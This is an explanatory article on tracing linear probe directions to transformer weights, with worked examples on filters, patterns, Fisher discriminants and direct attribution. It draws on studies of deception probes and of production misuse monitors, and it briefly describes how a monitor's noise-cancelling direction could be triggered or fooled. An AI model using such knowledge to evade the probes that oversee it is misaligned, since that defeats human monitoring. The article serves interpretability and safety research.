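# Linking linear probe directions to the weights that write them in neural networks

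## What are probe directions, and why trace them to weights?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from a neural network's internal activity, whether a concept is present in the input. The concept might be toxicity, the truth of a statement, or the state of one square on a game board. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries at each stage of its computation, and AI companies run them on live traffic to catch misuse. Apart from a constant, a trained linear probe is a single vector, which defines a direction in the space of the network's internal states. The further a state lies along this probe direction, the higher the probe's score.

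These internal states are activations, numbers that the network computes for each input using its weights. The weights are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. A probe uses only activations, so it can show that a concept is readable at some point in the network, but finding the weights that made it readable is a separate problem.

### How a transformer builds up its activations

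Most work on the problem concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

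Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After any layer it is an ordinary sum:

h = e + (a₁ + a₂ + …) + (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here h is the residual stream at one token, e is the embedding, the a's are the outputs of all attention heads so far and the m's are the outputs of all MLPs so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever it contains at layer 20, the embedding or some earlier component put there, and it stays until a later component cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate has a special claim to mean anything, which is a good reason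 to look for concepts in directions instead. (The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each block reads it. Most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains.)

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. The query-key part of a head compares tokens and produces a number Aᵢⱼ for how much token i takes from token j. The output-value part determines what moves. With xⱼ for the residual stream at token j, the head adds to token i the vector

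aᵢ = W_O W_V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The matrix W_V picks out what the head reads, and W_O sets the directions in which it can write. Heads often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so each head can write only to a small subspace of the stream.

An MLP splits more finely, into neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as

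m = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ is the read direction of neuron i, and the dot product x·kᵢ measures how far the incoming stream x points in that direction. A nonlinear function f turns the dot product into the neuron's activation. ReLU, a common choice for f, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its write direction, the value vector vᵢ, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Only the activation depends on the input, so anyone can inspect the value vector in the weights without running the model.

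The small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, so about 36,000 value vectors share a stream of 768 dimensions. Geva and colleagues sampled 120 of these vectors, listed the vocabulary tokens that each one promotes most, and asked graduate students to look for themes. One vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students could place 37% of the top tokens in a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. Many newer models use gated MLPs, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A neuron in a gated MLP has two read directions and multiplies the results, but it still has a single value vector.

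### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, labels them, runs the network on each and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The network's own weights stay frozen. The probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the probe direction, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy: −log p for an example that has the concept, −log(1 − p) for one that lacks it. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. In use, the probe flags any input for which p exceeds a threshold.

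This recipe is logistic regression. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares it with one that needs no optimisation, in which w is the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. The two recipes can give quite different directions from the same data, because the direction that reads a concept best (a filter) need not be the direction in which activations move when the concept changes (a pattern).

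In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest baseline computes w·h at every token and averages the results, while their best designs combine the tokens in more complex ways. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the roughly 8% of cases with middling scores to a language model lowered the error further, though with wide error bars. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also describes linear probes as low-compute classifiers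 that improve detection when combined with external ones.

### Starting from concepts and starting from parts

In probing, researchers start with a human concept and look for something in the network that corresponds to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability. It contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers start with the network, break it into parts, propose a function for each part and test the proposals. The survey counts both approaches as mechanistic interpretability, though a narrower usage of the term covers only reverse engineering.

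Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations. A probe can do well on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success does not show that the network uses the concept. They recommend treating a probe as a source of hypotheses that other methods must confirm.

A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and insults have the embedding (1, 0) while neutral words have (−1, 0). The network's one neuron has read direction (1, 0), a ReLU and value vector (0, 2). On an insult, the dot product of the embedding and the read direction is 1, so the neuron adds (0, 2) and the stream ends at (1, 2). On a neutral word, the dot product is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing and the stream stays at (−1, 0).

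A probe with w = (0, 1) now scores insults 2 and neutral words 0, and a probe with w = (1, 0) scores them 1 and −1. Both separate the words perfectly, so we can't use their accuracy to determine where each signal came from or whether later layers use it. The neuron produces the signal along (0, 1), while the signal along (1, 0) was already in the embedding. If later layers respond only to the vertical coordinate, the signal along (1, 0) has no further effect on the output.

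Inspecting the direction may not help much either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an attempt to interpret probe directions by listing the vocabulary tokens each one favours, but the tokens made no sense for any model, dataset or layer tested.

Some researchers train a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a concept in advance. This small network learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the stream has dimensions, according to Zhang and colleagues, and many of the directions match recognisable concepts. But like a probe, an autoencoder describes activations, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has paid little attention to how weights compute the structure found in them. Two of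 those colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, argue in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that analysing activation spaces in isolation will probably turn up features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may not be the features that the model's own computations use.

### The question as an equation

For a probe direction w, the problem is to find the weights that make w·h larger when the concept is present than when it is absent. Let Δ stand for the average over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it. Since h is a sum, the difference in score is a sum too:

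Δ(w·h) = Δ(w·e) + Δ(w·a₁) + Δ(w·a₂) + … + Δ(w·m₁) + Δ(w·m₂) + …

Splitting a score in this way is known as direct attribution. Within an MLP, the share of neuron i is

(w·vᵢ) × Δf(x·kᵢ)

A neuron contributes to the gap only if its value vector points partly along w and its activation differs between the two groups of inputs. In the toy network, the probe along (0, 1) has w·v = 2 and the neuron's activation differs by 1, so the neuron accounts for the whole gap of 2. For the probe along (1, 0), w·v is zero, and the gap comes from the embedding.

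The factor w·vᵢ depends only on the probe and the weights. The other factor depends on x, which earlier components wrote, so a full answer requires tracing the signal back from the neuron that writes it to whatever made that neuron fire.

The equation accounts for the probe's score, but to learn what a component does for the network, researchers need to intervene on it. Three kinds of intervention are common.

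- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes. Ablating the toy neuron cuts the (0, 1) probe's score on insults from 2 to 0 and leaves the (1, 0) probe untouched.
- **Patching** replaces a component's value in one run with its value from another. A researcher might copy an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
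- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the stream while the model runs, turning h into h + αw, to see whether the output shifts towards the concept. The weights stay as they were.

### What a link to weights would add

The most direct benefit of tracing a probe direction to weights would be an explanation of the signal the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that quotes a piece of harassment. The model may represent the toxicity internally but continue with a harmless word such as "removed", so an explanation of the output would miss what the probe detects.

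The researchers tested how separate a probe's score and the model's next-token prediction can be in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Ablating the features that fed only the toxicity probe lowered its score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the predicted next token. Ablating the features that fed only the prediction changed the token every time and left the score at about 102. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases. These features belong to a sparse substitute that replaced the MLPs, so the experiment doesn't trace the probes to the model's original weights.

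Knowing the source of a signal might also help predict when a probe will fail. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using pairs of examples in which the assistant's words were identical and only the instructions differed, calling for either honesty or deceit. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a deceptive example scores higher than an honest one (guessing gives 0.5). Four of the five probes stayed above 0.95 on new scenarios built in the same way, but the best score was only 0.706 on role-play scenarios where the deception was in the answer itself. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues at Google found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

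In both cases the researchers found the weakness by testing on new data. If they had known which heads and neurons raise the score, and roughly what each responds to, they could at least have guessed which inputs would leave those components inactive or set them off by accident. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) states that reusing an old probe on a replacement model assumes the new model's representation of the concept is close enough to the original for the same classifier to work. A probe direction alone gives no reason to expect the two representations to be that close.

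Tracing directions to weights could also help with editing a model. Steering has to act every time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and could target the components that produce a concept. In early work, Geva and colleagues made GPT-2's output almost 50% less toxic by turning up the value vectors of just 10 neurons. But Zhang and colleagues caution that if the chosen parameters miss the real mechanism, the edit may fall short, push the behaviour into other parts of the network or cause brittle side effects.

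## Does a probe point along the direction the model writes?

A linear probe usually does not point along the direction the model writes. Training finds the direction that best separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it, and that direction often has to cancel noise as well as detect the concept. The noise-cancelling part can resemble the value vectors of neurons unrelated to the concept, so listing the value vectors most similar to the probe may identify the wrong neurons as the concept's source.

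### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the network writes toxicity along (1, 0). Toxic texts average (1, 0) and harmless texts average (−1, 0). Individual texts scatter around these averages, mainly because another component adds a number n, which measures how informal the text is, to both coordinates. Informality is unrelated to toxicity in this example. With a little independent noise ε on each coordinate, a text's activation is

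h = (±1 + n + ε₁, n + ε₂)

where the sign is plus for toxic texts. If n has a variance of 1 and each ε has a variance of 0.1, the covariance matrix within each class is

Σ_W = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates. The off-diagonal 1s mean the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, because both include n.

A probe along the written direction, w = (1, 0), gives the score ±1 + n + ε₁. If the noise is Gaussian, it pushes 17% of texts to the wrong side of zero. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't detect toxicity on its own, but it is a nearly clean measurement of n, and a better probe subtracts it. The best probe has w = (1.1, −1) and the score

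w·h = ±1.1 + 0.1n + 1.1ε₁ − ε₂

Only a tenth of the informality is left, and the error rate falls to about 1%. But the probe now points further from the written direction, with a cosine of only 0.74 between the two (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

Suppose that one neuron in this network has the value vector (0, −1) and fires on semicolons, which are equally common in both classes. Its cosine with the probe direction is 0.67, almost as high as that of a neuron that writes toxicity. But toxicity never moves activations in the semicolon neuron's direction. The mean difference, which is the average toxic activation minus the average harmless one, is (2, 0), perpendicular to that neuron's value vector.

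| Value vector | What the neuron responds to | Cosine with the probe direction | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | toxicity | 0.74 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | semicolons | 0.67 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | informality | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The last row shows that the mean difference can mislead. It correctly makes the semicolon neuron look irrelevant, but it makes the informality neuron look relevant. Neither neuron contributes to the gap in the probe's score between toxic and harmless texts, because each neuron's average activation is the same in both classes, which no cosine computed from the weights can show.

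### Filters, patterns and the Fisher discriminant

Haufe and colleagues (2014) set out the distinction between the two directions in neuroimaging, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks. The filter, (1.1, −1) in the example, gives the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, and the pattern, (1, 0), gives the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept.

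For two classes there is a classical formula for the filter, the Fisher discriminant. With d for the mean difference, it is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ d

The direction Σ_W⁻¹d gives the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class differ a lot and more weight to those in which they differ little. In the example, Σ_W⁻¹ is [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] divided by 0.21. Multiplying it by d = (2, 0) gives (2.2, −2) divided by 0.21, which points along (1.1, −1).

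Logistic regression gives the same direction if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and the data are plentiful. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that this can fail when there are fewer examples than dimensions. If some direction then separates the training set perfectly, a weakly regularised logistic probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes.

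A short calculation leads from the filter back to the pattern. Let Σ be the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. It contains the scatter within each class plus the spread between the two means, so for classes of equal size

Σ = Σ_W + ¼ d dᵀ

Multiplying by the filter gives

Σw = Σ_W Σ_W⁻¹ d + ¼ d (d·w) = (1 + ¼ d·w) d

The bracket is a single number, so Σw points along the mean difference. In the example, Σ is [[2.1, 1], [1, 1.1]], and multiplying it by (1.1, −1) gives (1.31, 0). Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate of the activations and the probe's score, so a researcher who has only a trained probe and some activations can compute Σw directly.

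The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction. More generally, they do so if the noise along the written direction is uncorrelated with the noise in all other directions. Real activations rarely meet either condition.

The mean difference is also useful for tracing because the residual stream is a sum of what the embedding and the components write. The mean difference is therefore the sum of their individual mean differences between the two groups. The filter can't be split up this way, since it also depends on noise that the concept doesn't affect.

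Fel and colleagues show that the choice of direction matters when removing a concept. Deleting each activation's component along the filter removes only what one particular probe reads. In the toy example, a new probe trained on what remains would still reach an AUROC of 0.74. Deleting the component along the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, and no linear probe then beats guessing. Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. The encoder works as a filter because it computes how active a feature is, and the decoder works as a pattern because it writes the feature back into the activation.

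### Directions between the two

Nobody has to choose one extreme. Sadeghi and Becker study a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number of the researcher's choosing. Some λ is a practical necessity in large models, because a covariance matrix with thousands of rows has no inverse when the researcher estimates it from fewer examples than that. A small λ keeps most of the correction for noise. As λ grows, the added term swamps the covariance and w_λ turns towards the mean difference.

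In the example, w_λ points along (1.1 + λ, −1). A natural unit for λ is the average variance per dimension, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ. Here τ = 1.1. Increasing λ from 0 to τ changes the direction to (2.2, −1) and raises its cosine with the mean difference from 0.74 to 0.91. At λ = 10τ, the cosine exceeds 0.99.

Fel and colleagues use a different family that also passes through both directions. They look for the unit vector u that maximises

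R²(u) × V(u)^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the score u·h and the concept, and V is the variance of that score. With γ = 0, only prediction counts and the answer is the Fisher discriminant. With γ = 1, the answer is exactly the mean difference. As γ grows without limit, the concept drops out and the answer becomes the direction of greatest overall variance. The mean difference is therefore a compromise that favours directions along which the activations actually move a lot.

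### How far apart they are in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap on 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. They let each model reason step by step, then patched the activation at each reasoning token into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They trained each probe to predict from the activation whether the patched run would give the right answer.

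The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. These values are far above chance, since two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the share of the probe vector's squared length that lies along the pattern is the square of the cosine, which is only 9% in LLaMA and 5% in Qwen. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The formula above predicts this for an exact Fisher discriminant, so the result mostly confirms that the calculation also works for logistic probes on real activations.

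Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory system and user instructions and looked for directions that predict which one the model will follow. On the same data, they computed the mean difference, a Fisher-style direction and a logistic probe. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the mean difference and the Fisher-style direction was 0.02, hardly more than for random vectors. It was 0.07 between the mean difference and the logistic probe, and only 0.30 between the Fisher-style direction and the logistic probe, although both of these predicted the outcome well, with balanced accuracies of 0.97 and 0.92 at their best layers.

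Two good probes for the same concept often point in quite different directions, even when they are trained by the same method. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each on its own subset of 500 examples. The cosines between pairs of probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, with an average of 0.25. These differences must come from the samples, because logistic regression with their type of regularisation has a single minimum for any given sample. This rules out Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that training may have settled in different local minima. When there are more dimensions than examples, many directions fit the training data about equally well, and small differences between samples determine which one training finds.

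More overlap in the data makes probes more alike. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe, and any two versions shared about three quarters of their training questions. The least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For the pattern and the mean difference, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.99.

Suppose, as a rough model, that each toxicity probe is the sum of a part common to all ten and a random part of its own. The cosine between two probes is then the product of their cosines with the common part, so an average cosine of 0.25 between probes implies a cosine of about 0.5 between each probe and the common part. Averaging the ten vectors would raise this to about 0.88. Averaging can steady a probe direction in this way, but the result is still a filter.

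This instability is a separate problem for tracing. If a probe trained on a second sample of toxic comments has a cosine of 0.25 with the first probe, the neurons closest to each may well be different. Some researchers have chosen toxicity neurons by their cosine with a probe, so their choices may depend on which comments they sampled.

### Probing and steering favour different directions

If filters and patterns differ, the best direction for reading a concept should often be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each λ, they measured how well w_λ detects the concept and how strongly it steers the model. Steering harder always has more effect, so they compared directions at equal side effects, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

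In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best close to λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

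They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 settings. In 59 of them, the near-best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the near-best probing directions were. Their rule allowed some overlap between the two ranges, but the ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 59.

The angle between w_λ and the mean difference explains much of this. At λ = τ, the cosine between them was between 0.25 and 0.46. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the component of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the model's behaviour, and used this to predict how steering strength varies with λ. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or higher in all six cases.

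The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than both, beating the mean difference by 27% to 56%. But probing used long extracts from reviews, while steering used short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third, but the gap between probing and steering remained. The study therefore gives strong evidence that probing and steering work best in different regions of the family, but weak evidence about exactly where steering works best. It also covers only single directions from one family, and its probes are computed from a formula instead of trained.

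The instruction-conflict experiment supports the same conclusion. The unsteered model followed the system prompt in 13% of its coherent answers. Steering along the Fisher-style direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this to just 16%. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised it to 53%, and none of the four came close on its own. Some probe directions can therefore steer well, but detection accuracy is a poor guide to which ones. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference, so we don't know whether it would have worked even better.

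Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image model. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and penalised it for relying on the background. The penalty needs a background direction, and when they used the Fisher discriminant, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose steeply as γ increased and levelled off between γ = 1, the mean difference, and γ = 2. In related tests with the mean difference, all seven versions of the penalty they tried scored above 94%. Penalising the Fisher discriminant direction evidently left the classifier free to use the background through the directions in which the activations actually vary.

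These results are only indirect evidence about which weights write a concept. Steering shows how later layers respond to a direction, and those layers could in principle respond to something other than what earlier layers wrote. Still, training should favor later layers that read the directions earlier layers write. If so, we would expect steering to work along directions near the mean difference, as it does.

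### Comparing probes with Mahalanobis cosine

The cosines between good probes are low partly because ordinary cosine is poorly suited to comparing them. It counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. For example, if a stream's first coordinate has a variance of 1 and its second has a variance of 0.0001, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give almost identical scores to every input, because the coordinate on which they disagree is practically constant. Yet their cosine is 0.

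Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting with the covariance of the data:

cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores on that data. For the two perpendicular probes, it is 0.9998.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why lie-detection probes transfer to some kinds of falsehood and not to others. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each of several datasets, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and the target dataset's own probe accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probe did on that dataset, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The residual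 stream has 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in the data lay in fewer than 100 of them. A probe's weights in the other dimensions add noise to the ordinary cosine without affecting the probe's scores.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) confirmed the result across three models, several layers and 24 datasets. Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The paper also derives the relationship for balanced Gaussian classes and shows where it should fail. In one such case, where the reference direction is a mean difference instead of a Fisher-style probe, the share explained drops from 98% to 79%. The method also needs labelled data from the target dataset, so it can't predict transfer to a situation that nobody has sampled.

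Two probes with an ordinary cosine of 0.25 may be nearly interchangeable as monitors, but this can't be determined from their weight vectors alone. Mahalanobis cosine corrects the comparison between the probes. It does not make their directions more stable, so their dot products with individual value vectors can still differ widely.

Comparing a probe with a value vector is a different matter, because the two are different kinds of vector. A value vector is a movement of the activation, whereas a probe is a recipe for turning an activation into a score. If someone multiplies the second coordinate of the toy stream by 10, the semicolon neuron's value vector becomes (0, −10), and the probe must become (1.1, −0.1) to give the same scores. Their dot product is still 1, but the cosine falls from 0.67 to 0.09. Many researchers rescale in just this way when they standardise each coordinate before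 training a probe, and they have to undo it before they compare the weights with anything the model writes. (The difference in kind is also why carrying a probe back through a weight matrix requires the matrix's transpose.)

### Which direction to trace

The right direction to use depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Explaining why a deployed monitor flagged a particular input, or predicting what might fool it, requires the raw probe direction, because the monitor computes w·h with that direction, including its noise-cancelling part. In the toy monitor, the semicolon neuron raises the score by 1 for each unit of activation, so a text full of semicolons could set off a false alarm. The mean difference would not reveal this.

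The mean difference is the better guide to which weights write the concept into the residual stream, because it is the sum of the differences in what the components wrote. It is also more stable across samples, but it includes every difference between the two groups of examples, even those unrelated to the concept. In the account by Fel and colleagues, the pattern is identical to the written direction under the assumption that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data.

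Suppose that in the toy example's sample, toxic texts are also more informal, so that n averages 0.5 for them and −0.5 for harmless texts. The class means become ±(1.5, 0.5), and the mean difference tilts 18° away from the direction in which the network writes toxicity. The informality neuron now fires more on toxic texts and accounts for a real share of the gap, though it contributes nothing to toxicity. The filter turns by less than 3° because it was already cancelling informality. This robustness is particular to the example, since a filter will also use a correlated concept if doing so improves its predictions.

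Something similar may have happened in the instruction-conflict study. The mean difference predicted the model's choice with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 at best. A classifier that saw only surface features of the prompt, such as instruction type and style, reached 0.80. Much of the mean-difference direction may therefore reflect which types of instruction the model tends to follow. Sadeghi and Becker likewise report that Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

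The usual remedy is to collect pairs of examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For the bird classifier, Fel and colleagues computed the background direction from 64 birds, each shown once over land and once over water, so that the bird cancelled out. Text is harder to match this closely because changing whether a sentence is toxic or true nearly always changes its words.

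## Which components contribute to a probe's score?

Every component that writes to the residual stream before the probe reads it can contribute to the score. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the probe direction, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. Computing them takes a single run of the network, so this method, called direct attribution, is usually the first step in tracing a probe to weights. However, a large contribution may have nothing to do with the concept, and a component that contributes nothing directly may still be essential.

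### Splitting the score

The residual stream h is a sum, and the dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

w·h = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·a₂ + …) + (w·m₁ + w·m₂ + …)

This step involves no approximation. (If the blocks also add constant bias vectors, those get terms of their own.)

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and a small network has one head and one MLP. The table gives their outputs on two inputs that differ only in whether the concept is present.

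| Component | Output with the concept | Contribution | Output without it | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| MLP | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Whole stream | (3.5, 0) | 2.1 | (3.5, −1) | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The head contributes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 to the score. Only the head accounts for the difference in score between the input with the concept and the one without it. The embedding and the MLP seem to supply almost half of the score on the first input, but they supply the same amount when the concept is absent.

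Each term splits further. An MLP's contribution is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds its activation times w·vᵢ. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution at token i is

w·aᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w·W_O W_V xⱼ)

and each term shows how much of the score the head brought from token j. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) makes both kinds of split for probes that predict a relation between entities. A positive score for a head or token counts as evidence for the predicted relation, and a negative score counts against it. These probes take the contributions of individual heads as separate inputs instead of reading the summed stream, so training can weight the heads differently.

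Researchers can also group the terms by layer. If they apply the same probe direction after every layer, the rise in the score across a layer is the total its heads and neurons contributed. Palit and colleagues plot the score after each layer for each concept and mark the steepest single rise, which is a sensible place to start looking for the individual heads and neurons that write the direction.

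### From output logits to probe scores

Researchers first used this method to explain a model's outputs. The last step of a language model multiplies the normalised final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of u with the stream is that token's logit, from which the model computes the token's probability. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines direct logit attribution as projecting each component's output onto the unembedding vector of the token in question. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) instead projects each output onto a direction found from activations and calls this direct feature attribution.

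Replacing the unembedding vector u with the probe direction w barely changes the arithmetic, but it changes what a contribution means. The unembedding vector is part of the model, so a component that contributes to a logit contributes to the output. The probe direction comes from the researcher, and a component can raise the probe's score without affecting anything the model does. Fewer components can contribute when the probe is in a middle layer, because those in later layers can't affect its score.

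### Why contrasts matter

Raw contributions mislead most when a component writes nearly the same vector on every input. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer then write roughly its negative, erasing about 90% of it.

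Janiak and colleagues chose four prompts on which the first head appeared to favour the correct next word over the runner-up. In one prompt, about where something was in a cupboard, the correct word was "bottom". When they fed the head unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt, its attribution hardly changed. The head's output happens to point along the unembedding vector for "bottom" whatever the input is, so the head can't have been using the sentence to find the answer. When they did the same to the other heads with high attributions, those attributions changed a great deal.

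Subtracting the contributions on a matched input removes any such constant part, so the head would have scored close to zero. But the subtraction keeps the effects of every other difference between the inputs, such as length or topic, so it works less well when the inputs are poorly matched.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a shared topic. One prompt asks about something unknowable, such as a fictional person, and another asks for something unsafe. Each of these two prompts has a control that the models answer normally, made by changing as few words as possible. To score an attention head, they subtract its output on the control from its output on the refused prompt, project the difference onto the direction of interest, and average over the pairs.

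### Cosine, contribution and change

There are now three numbers that a researcher could use to rank neurons, and they can give three different answers. Here are three neurons with the same probe, w = (0.6, 0.8):

| Neuron | Value vector | Cosine with the probe | Activation without the concept | Activation with it | Contribution with the concept | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
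| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0.18 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neuron A has a perfect cosine but barely fires. The cosine is computed from the weights alone, so it only describes the direction a neuron would write in if it were active. Neuron B contributes the most to this input's score, which helps explain why the score is as high as it is, but it contributes the same amount without the concept. Neuron C has a low cosine but accounts for the whole gap in score between the inputs with and without the concept, because it has a long value vector and fires only when the concept is present.

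The gap between cosine and change can be large in real models. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four language models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They computed how much each neuron's contribution to a toxicity probe changed. This compares two versions of a model instead of two kinds of input, but the arithmetic is the same. Between 52% and 58% of neurons lowered the score. The others raised it, which offset much of the decrease but still left a net fall.

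They also took the 256 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine with the probe and set their activations to their averages after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect on toxic output in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect therefore came from neurons that this cosine ranking left out.

### What normalisation does to the sum

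A probe's score splits exactly into contributions from each component when the probe reads the raw residual stream. Many probes read a normalised version, and logits are always computed from one. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales all the others.

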